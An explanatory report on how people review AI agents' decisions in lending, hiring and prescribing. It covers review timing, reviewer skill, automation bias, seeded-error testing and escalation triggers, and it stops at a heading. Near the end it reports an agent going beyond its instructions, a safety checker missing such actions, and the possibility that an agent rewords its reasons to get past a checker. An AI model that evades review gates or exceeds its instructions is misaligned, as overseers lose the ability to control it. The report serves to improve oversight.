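# Human review of AI agents' decisions: who should review, and when

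## What it means for a person to review an AI agent's decision

Human review of an AI agent's decision means that a person checks what the agent has decided about somebody and can change it. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with little human direction. It reads documents, queries other systems and acts on the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts this with a basic chatbot, which produces a single output per query. An agent gives the reviewer more to check, and produces it faster than the reviewer can read.

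An agent's decision is an output that determines or influences what happens to a person. A hiring agent may read applications and reject most of the applicants before a recruiter opens a file. A lending agent may refuse a loan, or may only produce the credit score that a bank employee relies on to refuse it. The score counts as a decision because it influences the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Baum and Laux (2026) cite this ruling in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, their analysis of human involvement in AI systems.

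Agents also make decisions through conversation. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs an agent that can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent asks patients about their symptoms, their other drugs and changes in their medical history. If it finds a prescription ineligible for renewal, the patient can have a video consultation with a doctor, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Both the renewal and the referral are decisions made by the agent.

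The reviewer is the person who checks an agent's decision and has the power to change it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to particular people and train them to do. It adds that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. A bank employee who reviews an agent's refusals, for example, must be able to recognise a wrong refusal and reverse it.

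### Four points at which a person can review

Statutes have their own tests for what counts as real review, but in practice much depends on when the person looks at the decision. There are four possible times.

| Review point | Who waits | What the reviewer can still undo | Whom the decision has already affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synchronous review:** a person checks while the agent or the affected person waits, before the decision takes effect | The agent, the affected person, or both | The whole decision | Nobody, apart from the wait |
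| **Held review:** the agent finishes its work, but nothing takes effect until a person later releases it | The affected person; the agent goes on to other cases | The whole decision | Nobody, apart from a longer wait |
| **Batch review:** a person checks a group of decisions after they have taken effect | Nobody | Whatever the organisation can reverse, and the agent's future behaviour | Everybody in the batch |
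| **Appeal review:** a person checks because the affected person asks | The person who appeals, usually with the decision in force | Whatever the organisation can reverse in that case | The person who appeals, and anyone with the same complaint who stayed silent |

Synchronous review takes two forms. Suppose a lender's agent proposes refusing an application while the applicant is on the phone. The lender can require an employee to approve the refusal before it takes effect, which Baum and Laux call a gate. If the employee is inattentive, the applicant has to wait. The lender can instead give the employee thirty seconds to object and then let the refusal stand, which Baum and Laux call a switch. In that case, a wrong refusal goes through if the employee isn't paying attention.

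*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system from Google that uses held review. An agent interviewed patients, played by actors, about their symptoms and history, then drafted a case note and a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician read both alongside the transcript, edited them, and either authorised the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The physician could do this at any time after the interview. Only the advice was held, though. In a conversation, some of what an agent says nearly always takes effect before a reviewer sees it. Here, the agent's questions and remarks went to the patient without waiting for the physician, so a second agent screened every message for individual medical advice before it was sent.

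In batch review, the reviewer sees decisions after they have affected people, and can at best make amends. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who reviewed chat logs between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students of a university statistics course. By the time a tutor saw a misleading explanation, the student had already read it, and the tutor couldn't contact the student because the logs had no names. The tutors could influence the assistant's later behaviour, but only a little, since their feedback went into one update of the model during the three-month study. Batch review can, however, reveal faults that reviewing cases one by one would miss because they show up only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues give the example of unfairness between groups, which can't be seen in a single rejection.

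Appeal review takes the organisation the least work, since the people affected look for the errors. But they are less likely to report some errors than others. For example, somebody who receives a loan that the agent should have refused is unlikely to complain. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) also points out that people do not always know that an automated system decided about them. Those who do not know have no particular reason to ask for a human check. A request for human review can also come before the decision, and it then differs from an appeal because the case moves to a person before the agent has decided anything.

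One deployment can pass through several of these points. The Utah Department of Commerce has set out such a sequence for Legion, a second company with a prescription-renewal agent in the state. The first 250 requests get held review, in which a physician must review each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. Physicians must agree with the agent in more than 98% of these cases, which allows at most four disagreements. The next 1,000 requests get batch review, in which physicians review the cases retrospectively and must agree in more than 99% of them, which allows at most nine disagreements. After that, only monthly random samples get batch review. A patient's protection therefore depends on when the request is made and, after the first 1,250 requests, on chance.

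### The two meanings of "asynchronous"

The literature often sorts review into synchronous and asynchronous, but "asynchronous" can mean review either before or after a decision takes effect. Vedadi and colleagues call their arrangement asynchronous oversight because the physician works at a different time from the interview, though still before anything happens to the patient. Faas and colleagues also call the tutors' work asynchronous, but their students had the answers long before a tutor opened the log. A hospital that asks a supplier for "asynchronous human oversight" could receive either, and only the first kind lets a reviewer stop a bad decision before it affects a patient.

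Baum and Laux classify review by whether a person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, however long the delay, which seems the right boundary. If an organisation releases decisions only after a nightly check, they call the check "synchronous with latency". They reserve "asynchronous" for periodic review whose corrections affect the system's future behaviour. With the terms "held review" and "batch review", readers can tell the two cases apart without having to remember which sense of "asynchronous" an author meant.

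The moment a decision takes effect is less clear when the decision works by influencing someone else's choice. A rejection email takes effect when it is sent, but a low place in a ranking of applicants takes effect when a recruiter stops reading the list, and nobody records that moment. An organisation that wants to review decisions before they take effect first has to work out when that happens.

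### What a reviewer catches

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, 30 of them wrong, and a reviewer needs six minutes to check each decision.

An override, a reviewer's change to an agent's decision, is the easiest thing to count, and pilots tend to publish overrides and agreement rates. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the pilot's first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians therefore disagreed with a renewal recommendation in roughly six or seven of every hundred cases, not counting any disagreement over the other 28%. These figures don't establish who was right. The physicians worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

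To judge a reviewer, one has to know which decisions were correct. Two rates then matter. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions shown to the reviewer that the reviewer calls wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer calls wrong. Suppose a reviewer sees all of the imaginary agent's decisions, catches 24 of the 30 wrong ones and objects to 97 of the 970 correct ones. The catch rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%, but only about one in five of the 121 decisions the reviewer objects to is actually wrong, because correct decisions are so much more common.

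Either rate is useless without the other. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a problem of signal detection, makes the point that a test which scores only the errors found will reward suspicion. A reviewer who objects to nine decisions in ten at random has a catch rate of 90% and no skill whatever. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about telling signals from noise, therefore separates how well a person discriminates from how readily the person objects. The measure of the first is

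d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer with 80% and 10% scores about 2.1. The one who objects at random scores zero. How readily a reviewer ought to object is a separate matter and depends on what a missed error costs compared with a false alarm.

An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches, only if it knows which decisions are wrong. In live work nobody knows this, so the organisation has to place known wrong decisions, called seeded errors, in the reviewer's queue. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a test of this sort, in which the system blocks the seeded errors from being carried out.

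Such a test is mainly meant to detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. The European Union's TechDispatch describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Mitchell and colleagues mention a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with a system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Almost any reviewer who opens a case with the agent's verdict at the top is exposed to this effect.

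Automation bias is hard to see in ordinary statistics. A reviewer who approves all of the imaginary agent's 1,000 decisions is right 970 times and raises no false alarms, but misses all 30 errors. With the same reviewer, Legion's agent would pass both of its thresholds with an agreement rate of 100%. A high agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the agent is good or the reviewer is careless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* concludes that where approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy states.

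### More decisions than anyone can check

At six minutes each, 1,000 decisions take 100 hours to review. One reviewer can check 80 in an eight-hour day, so checking all of them in a day would take twelve and a half reviewers, without allowing for breaks, absences or tiredness. Even if the reviewers never missed an error, they would spend three hours and twenty minutes of work for every wrong decision they found. Few organisations that bought an agent to save labour will pay for that. The six minutes also covers only judging the outcome, and an agent may take dozens of actions to reach a single decision. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, consider it impossible for people to approve each action when the sequence is long. They suggest fitting human decisions to the risk, sensitivity and reversibility of the action, through approval checkpoints,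 live monitoring, batch review or oversight with the help of other AI systems.

Suppose the organisation hires one reviewer, who checks 80 randomly chosen decisions a day. On average, two or three of those will be wrong, and more than 27 other wrong decisions a day will go through unreviewed. To do better, the organisation has to choose whom to employ, what to show them, and when. It can have the agent escalate certain cases, which means passing them to a person, in response to a rule or signal called a trigger. Legion's agent must escalate if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. Such triggers work for dangers that somebody anticipated. The TechDispatch cautions against assuming that a system will hand over every unusual case, since automated systems often cannot judge the limits of their own competence.

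The choice of reviewer and the choice of when to review depend on each other, because the value of a review depends on both the reviewer's expertise and what can still be changed. In the earlier example, the 80 random decisions include 2.4 wrong ones on average. Suppose a novice catches 25% of wrong decisions and a specialist catches 75%. A novice who reviews the decisions before they take effect stops 0.6 wrong ones a day, and nobody is harmed by those. A specialist who reviews them the next morning finds 1.8, but all of those have already affected someone.

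The better choice depends on the decision. If the agent refused a loan, the bank can still call the applicant and offer it, so the specialist is probably the better choice. If the agent rejected a job applicant and the post has been filled, the specialist's finding comes too late for that applicant, but it may still help later ones. For example, if ten of the 30 daily errors occur because the agent misreads a certain foreign diploma, a specialist who recognises the pattern and gets the fault fixed prevents ten wrong decisions a day from then on.

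## Choosing reviewers and testing what they can catch

A specialist may notice that an agent has misread a foreign diploma because they know the diploma, because they know that such agents have trouble with unfamiliar documents, or because they opened the scan instead of reading the agent's summary. People who have one of these kinds of knowledge often lack the others, and a job title such as "credit officer" or "physician" shows only that someone knows the subject.

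### What a reviewer may need to know

Reviewers who know the subject, such as credit, a particular job or medicine, can see when a plausible decision is wrong. A reviewer who knows no pharmacology will approve the renewal of a drug that clashes with another on the patient's list, because nothing on the screen looks odd. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, write that programs can check code automatically and its errors surface quickly, whereas legal work has to be verified by a qualified practitioner. Decisions about loans, jobs and treatment mostly resemble the legal work.

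The reviewer may also need to know how the system tends to fail. Language models make mistakes that people seldom make. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers, losing track of a long task, sensitivity to small changes in wording and misstated confidence. A reviewer who expects human mistakes will look for poor judgement and won't think to check whether a document exists. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), subject experts assessing a system that answered questions about scholarly papers overlooked citations it had made up. The paper's hypothesis is that they didn't know this was a common failure and didn't have time to check references. The equivalent in lending would be a refusal based on a missed payment that appears nowhere in the applicant's bank statements.

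Reviewers also need the facts of the case, and an agent's summary can omit an important fact even when every line is accurate. Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant for a two-year gap in employment, and the covering letter explains that the applicant was caring for a child. If the summary omits the letter, even a reviewer who knows a lot about hiring will agree with the rejection if they read only the summary. The same thing can happen between agents. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI judge of teaching videos in which one agent watches the video and writes a report, and another scores factual accuracy from the report alone. If the report omits a wrong diagram, the score won't reflect the error.

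Finally, a reviewer has to know which rules bind the decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system whose supplier set minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own test of fairness. It is unclear whether the employer's reviewer is bound by that test. A reviewer who doesn't know the employer's own obligations could approve a shortlist that meets the supplier's test but breaches those obligations.

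Hardly anyone has all of this knowledge, so organisations divide the work. Gaube and colleagues suggest that domain experts judge individual outputs, developers compare the system's performance with benchmarks, and compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for a gradual decline in the AI's performance. Knowing the facts of the case is harder to delegate, because whoever judges an individual decision needs access to the original documents and time to read them.

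### When an override helps

Even a knowledgeable reviewer can make an agent's decisions worse. If a decision is yes-or-no, such as whether to grant a loan, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the agent helps only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree.

Suppose the agent is right 97% of the time and the reviewer 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions, the agent makes 30 errors, and the reviewer gets 27 of those cases right. Of the agent's 970 correct decisions, the reviewer gets 97 wrong. The reviewer is right in 27 of their 124 disagreements, or about 22%. If the reviewer's decision always stands, the organisation corrects 27 errors but introduces 97, and accuracy falls from 97% to 90%.

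In general, if the agent's accuracy is *a* and the reviewer's is *r*, the reviewer's share of correct disagreements is

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)],

which exceeds one half only when *r* is greater than *a*.

If the reviewer's decision always prevails, the reviewer has in effect replaced the agent, and the organisation gets the reviewer's accuracy regardless of whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer catches all 30 but is right only 90% of the time overall. The reviewer must then be wrong in 100 cases that the agent got right, so the reviewer is right in 30 of 130 disagreements, or 23%.

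New information can change the result. Suppose an agent refuses a loan because no salary has arrived for three months, but a bank employee learns from the employer that the applicant's salary now goes to another account. The employee should override the refusal. The agent's 97% is an average over all its cases, so it is a poor guide to a case in which the agent lacked the decisive fact.

An organisation can also limit overrides to cases where the agent is weak and the reviewer is strong. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applications include the troublesome foreign diploma, and the agent gets ten of them wrong while the reviewer gets 90% right. The reviewer would correct nine errors and introduce one, reducing total errors from 30 to 22. In the other 980 applications, with the same 90% accuracy, the reviewer would be right in only 18 of 114 disagreements. Letting the reviewer override the agent only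 on applications with the diploma, and sending other disagreements to a second person, therefore works better than letting the reviewer override any decision.

The threshold for overriding the agent changes when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If approving an unsafe prescription does four times as much harm as needlessly sending a patient to a doctor, stopping a renewal does less harm on average whenever the reviewer has more than a one-in-five chance of being right. It would then make sense to follow a reviewer who is right in 22% of disagreements. An organisation therefore has to decide how harmful each mistake is before it can tell its reviewers when to override.

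### What 1,411 professionals did with an AI's advice

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that professionals can fail this test. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources (HR). Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to lend to or to hire.

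The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The HR professionals tried to pick the person who had done more sums, and the bankers tried to pick the person who had repaid more. Both groups saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

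Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The AI graded each applicant. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and told those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs equally little. Even when the AI's grades differed most, they chose the applicant it preferred only about 55% of the time, where tossing a coin would have given 50%. This cost them money, as the average results show:

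| Condition | Banking: points repaid on a loan of 100 | Hiring: correct sums by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, professionals' choices | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Generic AI, professionals' choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, its recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI, professionals' choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, its recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals chose no better than chance, and AI advice didn't improve their choices. The fair AI gave somewhat worse advice than the generic one because it had less information, but following either would have worked better than the professionals' own judgement.

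The AIs did affect whom the professionals chose. Without AI, when a woman was paired with a man and their other characteristics were equal, being a woman raised her chance of being chosen by 4.2 percentage points, to about 54%. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, concludes that this preference disappeared with the fair AI and, with the generic AI, turned into discrimination against women. The longer report is more cautious, describing a preference for women that was weaker with either AI and that reversed among male professionals who had the generic one.

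Without AI, Italian applicants paired with a German were 2.8 points less likely to be chosen, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants favoured their compatriots by about 3.5 points. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI ignored nationality but did not change German participants' bias against Italians. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

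Telling people about the system's bias doesn't seem to have been enough. Participants rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one, and those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An organisation would learn little by asking reviewers how carefully they check.

The 13 participants who were interviewed asked for clearer guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override, and complained that they never learned whether their choices had turned out well. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness, and one said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends giving people data on their own performance and possible biases.

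The tasks were artificial, which limits what we can learn from the study about expertise. Experience in recruitment doesn't help someone guess how fast a stranger adds up numbers. The participants had no CV to read and nobody to telephone, so they could never find a fact that the AI lacked. Some of them objected to the choice of characteristics and to the form of the advice. They also chose between two people with a recommendation on the screen, rather than checking a decision that an agent had already made. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often a loan officer would wrongly override an agent at work, but better evidence that professionals without guidance don't automatically suspect a biased system more than a fair one.

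### Where experience helps

Medical imaging studies test expertise more closely, since the readers do something like their real job and researchers can give them wrong advice. In the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists received correct suggestions for the first ten cases, to build trust, and wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that very experienced readers resisted the wrong suggestions better than novices but still rated fewer than half of those cases correctly.

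Later experiments found experts more resistant to AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with a correct or incorrect AI estimate of the cancer risk, and asked what should happen to the patient next.

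| Experiment and measure | Readers | Correct advice or no AI | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues): correct ratings | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans with a false AI finding: rated unremarkable | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
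| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Written breast-imaging cases (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues): correct next step | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In all three experiments, less experienced readers lost more. The experiments differed in how well experts resisted the system's errors, possibly because some errors were more obvious than others. The wrong risk estimates in the residents' study were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the advanced residents evidently noticed, since their median confidence in those estimates was 1 out of 5. The radiologists reading mammograms had just seen the system get ten cases right in a row. The two later experiments were also small. One had ten residents in each group, and the other had nine readers of brain scans in total. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*,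 another 2026 review, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Experience is much less useful for predicting who benefits from AI overall. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Some became more accurate with the AI and some less. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and accuracy without AI didn't predict which radiologists improved. The effect depended instead on whether the AI was right, since its errors made the radiologists less accurate.

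In other studies, the least experienced clinicians gained the most from a model's help. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke treatment, found that support from a language model raised non-specialists' share of correct decisions from 60% to 85%, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. In a 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases. The differences between the levels were significant before the physicians saw a model's suggestions but not afterwards.

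Reviewers are useful only if they can catch wrong decisions, and such results don't measure that ability. Someone who copies a good system's answers will score nearly as well as the system but miss every one of its errors. Junior staff's gains from an AI's help are therefore not evidence that they can review as well as senior staff.

It also matters whether the task is part of the expert's own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. In all four, domain experts did tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine that found it used paid online workers with no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable.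 Experts may do little better than novices when they review work outside their field or when nobody holds them responsible for the outcome.

The evidence favours choosing reviewers with experience in the exact kind of decision, then measuring what each one catches. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, found that a person's ability when working with AI is a distinct trait from their ability when working alone. A reviewer's qualifications are evidence only of their ability when working alone.

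### How to test a reviewer

Planting errors in a reviewer's queue takes some care. Dong and colleagues changed some of their AI judge's scores for 12 teaching videos, then showed the results to 12 people with teaching experience. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong but didn't know about the planted errors. Each planted score was at least two points off on a five-point scale. Some were too high and others too low, so a participant who was suspicious only of high scores would have missed many of them. The researchers planted 34 errors and later discarded eight, because experts disagreed about the right score or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone.

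Although the participants had already watched and scored the videos themselves, they caught only 44% of the remaining errors, and they objected to 10% of the correct scores. Those who recognised an error did not always revise their own score, so a test should record separately whether reviewers notice an error and what they do about it.

The sensitivity measure d′ makes such results comparable. The participants' d′ was about 1.1. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and objects to 5% of correct decisions scores

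d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.05) = 0.52 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.2.

A reviewer with the same d′ who objected more readily would catch 86% of errors and raise false alarms on 14% of correct decisions. The two reviewers differ only in how much evidence they want before they object. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI's recommendations can shift this threshold, changing which errors people make while their overall performance looks the same. An organisation should look at both rates as well as d′. Training may help a reviewer with a low d′, but one with a good d′ and a badly placed threshold mainly needs to be told how serious each kind of mistake is.

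Small tests give imprecise estimates of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If a reviewer catches ten out of ten, the rate is 100%, for which z is infinite, so testers correct for small counts, commonly by adding a half to the number caught and one to the number of errors. This turns ten out of ten into 95%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so the seeds should cover many kinds of case. It also reports that in one medical school's practical exams, many candidates with high overall marks had missed steps essential to patient safety. Testers should therefore score reviewers separately on the most dangerous errors.

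Reviewers who score well on a test partly by luck will usually do worse on the next one. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the same X-rays to measure both radiologists' skill and their improvement. They found a relationship between the two that disappeared when they used separate cases. An organisation that selects reviewers on one set of seeded errors should use a fresh set to estimate how much they will catch.

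Seeded errors show only whether reviewers catch the mistakes somebody thought to plant. Blind second review can reveal others. A second person decides a sample of real cases from the original documents, without seeing the agent's decision or the first reviewer's. Where the answers differ, a panel can settle the case. If reviewers agree with the agent much more often when they can see its decision than when they can't, the agent is probably influencing them.

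The second person makes mistakes too, and the level of agreement between experts limits what any such test can measure. If two experts are each right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, with independent errors, they will agree only 90.5% of the time. If one of them checks an agent that is right 97% of the time, they will disagree in 77 of 1,000 cases, and the expert will be wrong in about 63% of those. Scoring a reviewer against one expert's answers would therefore penalise the reviewer for being right when the expert is wrong. In the teaching-video study, the typical participant's blind scores differed from the group's consensus by 0.87 points on average, which is a good reason to plant errors of two points or more.

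Unfair decisions are harder to seed than inaccurate ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to both. To test for unfairness, the organisation first has to decide which standard of fairness applies, or nobody can say whether a reviewer was right to object. It could then seed pairs of applicants who differ only in gender, say, but receive different decisions. The reviewer would have to see both, since each decision might look fine by itself.

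### Rare errors and the rate of seeding

A reviewer who does well in a test may still miss most errors at work, because errors are rarer there. Signal detection theory explains why this can happen even to someone who is paying full attention. The evidence in a case is usually ambiguous, and a sensible reviewer needs stronger evidence to object when the agent is rarely wrong. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this model, in which the best threshold for objecting depends on how common errors are and what each outcome is worth.

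If both mistakes cost the same and a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to arise from a wrong decision as from a correct one. When half the decisions are wrong, that ratio is 1. When 3% are wrong, it is about 32. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.2 who follows this rule would get these results:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
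|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 53% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 30% | 0.4% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. With 3% of decisions wrong, the reviewer corrects about nine of the 30 errors in 1,000 decisions and introduces three or four, so the overrides help, but 21 of the original errors remain. The reviewer who catches 70% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate would correct 21 and introduce 48 or 49. If a missed error does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold is lower, and at that threshold the reviewer catches about 55% of errors and objects to 2% of correct decisions.

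Real reviewers may adjust in the same direction, though they don't calculate like this. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists' thresholds shift, without their noticing, when an AI sorts scans into reading lists, some with more cancers than usual. Boredom and trust in a system that is nearly always right would lower the catch rate further.

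How often errors are planted therefore affects the result. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in the teaching-video study, about a quarter of the scores in the analysis were planted errors. People who see an error in every third or fourth case have good reason to stay suspicious, so they probably catch a larger share of errors than they would with an agent that is wrong 3% of the time.

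Sparse seeding is more realistic but slow. Estimating a catch rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 seeded errors. If one in 100 decisions in the queue is a seed, a reviewer who checks 80 decisions a day will need about 100 working days to see them all. At five in 100 it takes 20 days, but the reviewer sees nearly three times as many wrong decisions as in ordinary work, counting both the seeds and the agent's own errors.

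An organisation can avoid this by running two tests. A short session with many seeded errors, away from live work, measures d′, which in the model doesn't depend on how common errors are. A few seeded errors in the live queue then show what share the reviewers catch under ordinary conditions. With ten reviewers and one seeded error in every 100 decisions, the organisation would have its 80 results in ten working days, though only for the team as a whole.

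## Stopping a decision for a person before it takes effect

A reviewer can stop a wrong decision only if it reaches them, so an organisation that reviews decisions before they take effect has to choose which ones to hold, whom to send them to, and what happens if nobody reviews them in time.

### An escalation from start to finish

Suppose a lender's agent is about to refuse a loan to a self-employed applicant, and the lender requires a person to review any refusal based on irregular income before it is sent. Software outside the agent should enforce this rule, because the agent might overlook an instruction and send the refusal without review. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends placing the check at a gateway that the agent's actions must pass through.

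The system then routes the case to a reviewer, who should be able to read a sole trader's accounts. The first reviewer available may not have that skill. The lender therefore needs a record of which kinds of error each reviewer catches, ideally from tests with deliberately planted errors.

The reviewer also needs enough information to judge the decision. AWS recommends sending the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent did. If the decision is to refuse an application, the reviewer should also have the applicant's original documents.

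The reviewer approves the refusal, changes it or asks for more information, and that choice has to control what the software does next. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the agent. If a loan officer rejects the refusal and the letter still goes out at midnight, the lender has recorded the disagreement but has not stopped the refusal.

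A decision waiting for review needs a timeout in case nobody answers. AWS suggests then passing it to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that writes software. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ends its run if it needs a person's approval and has nobody to ask, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Decisions about people often have no safe default. If a patient's tablets run out on Friday, holding the renewal until Monday may do more harm than approving it hastily. If a lender lets a refusal take effect after an hour without review, errors go through unseen. The organisation has to choose a default for each kind of decision, based on how a delay would affect the person waiting.

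### Four kinds of trigger

Fixed rules escalate certain kinds of cases to a person, such as loans above a set amount, actions that nobody can undo, and protected topics like pregnancy. AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone, must notify an operator of medium-risk ones, and needs approval for anything high-risk or irreversible.

A rule that stops every irreversible action for review will stop more decisions in some kinds of work than in others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents built on its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the actions were software engineering. A hiring agent routinely sends rejection emails, which are also irreversible, so the rule would stop most of its decisions.

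An agent can also refer a decision to a person when it is uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that it may still ask at the wrong moments. Only 11% of its stops were for approval or confirmation. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice of approaches.

To use an agent's uncertainty as a trigger for review, an organisation needs a calibrated estimate of the chance that each decision is wrong. If the estimates are calibrated, about 10% of the decisions given a 10% chance of error will turn out to be wrong. An organisation that knows the right answers for a sample of past cases can correct the agent's estimates by comparing them with how often the agent was wrong.

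A second model can check the agent's work and flag problems. Anthropic built a two-stage checker for Claude Code. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower stage then rechecked whatever the filter had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

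When this checker flags an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This reduces interruptions in coding, but it suits decisions about people less well, because the agent could reword its reasons for refusing someone without changing the refusal.

Finally, the affected person can ask for a human to review the decision. This trigger doesn't depend on the agent recognising its own limits, and the person may know a fact that the agent lacks. But the organisation can't control how many people ask.

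### When a review is worth its cost

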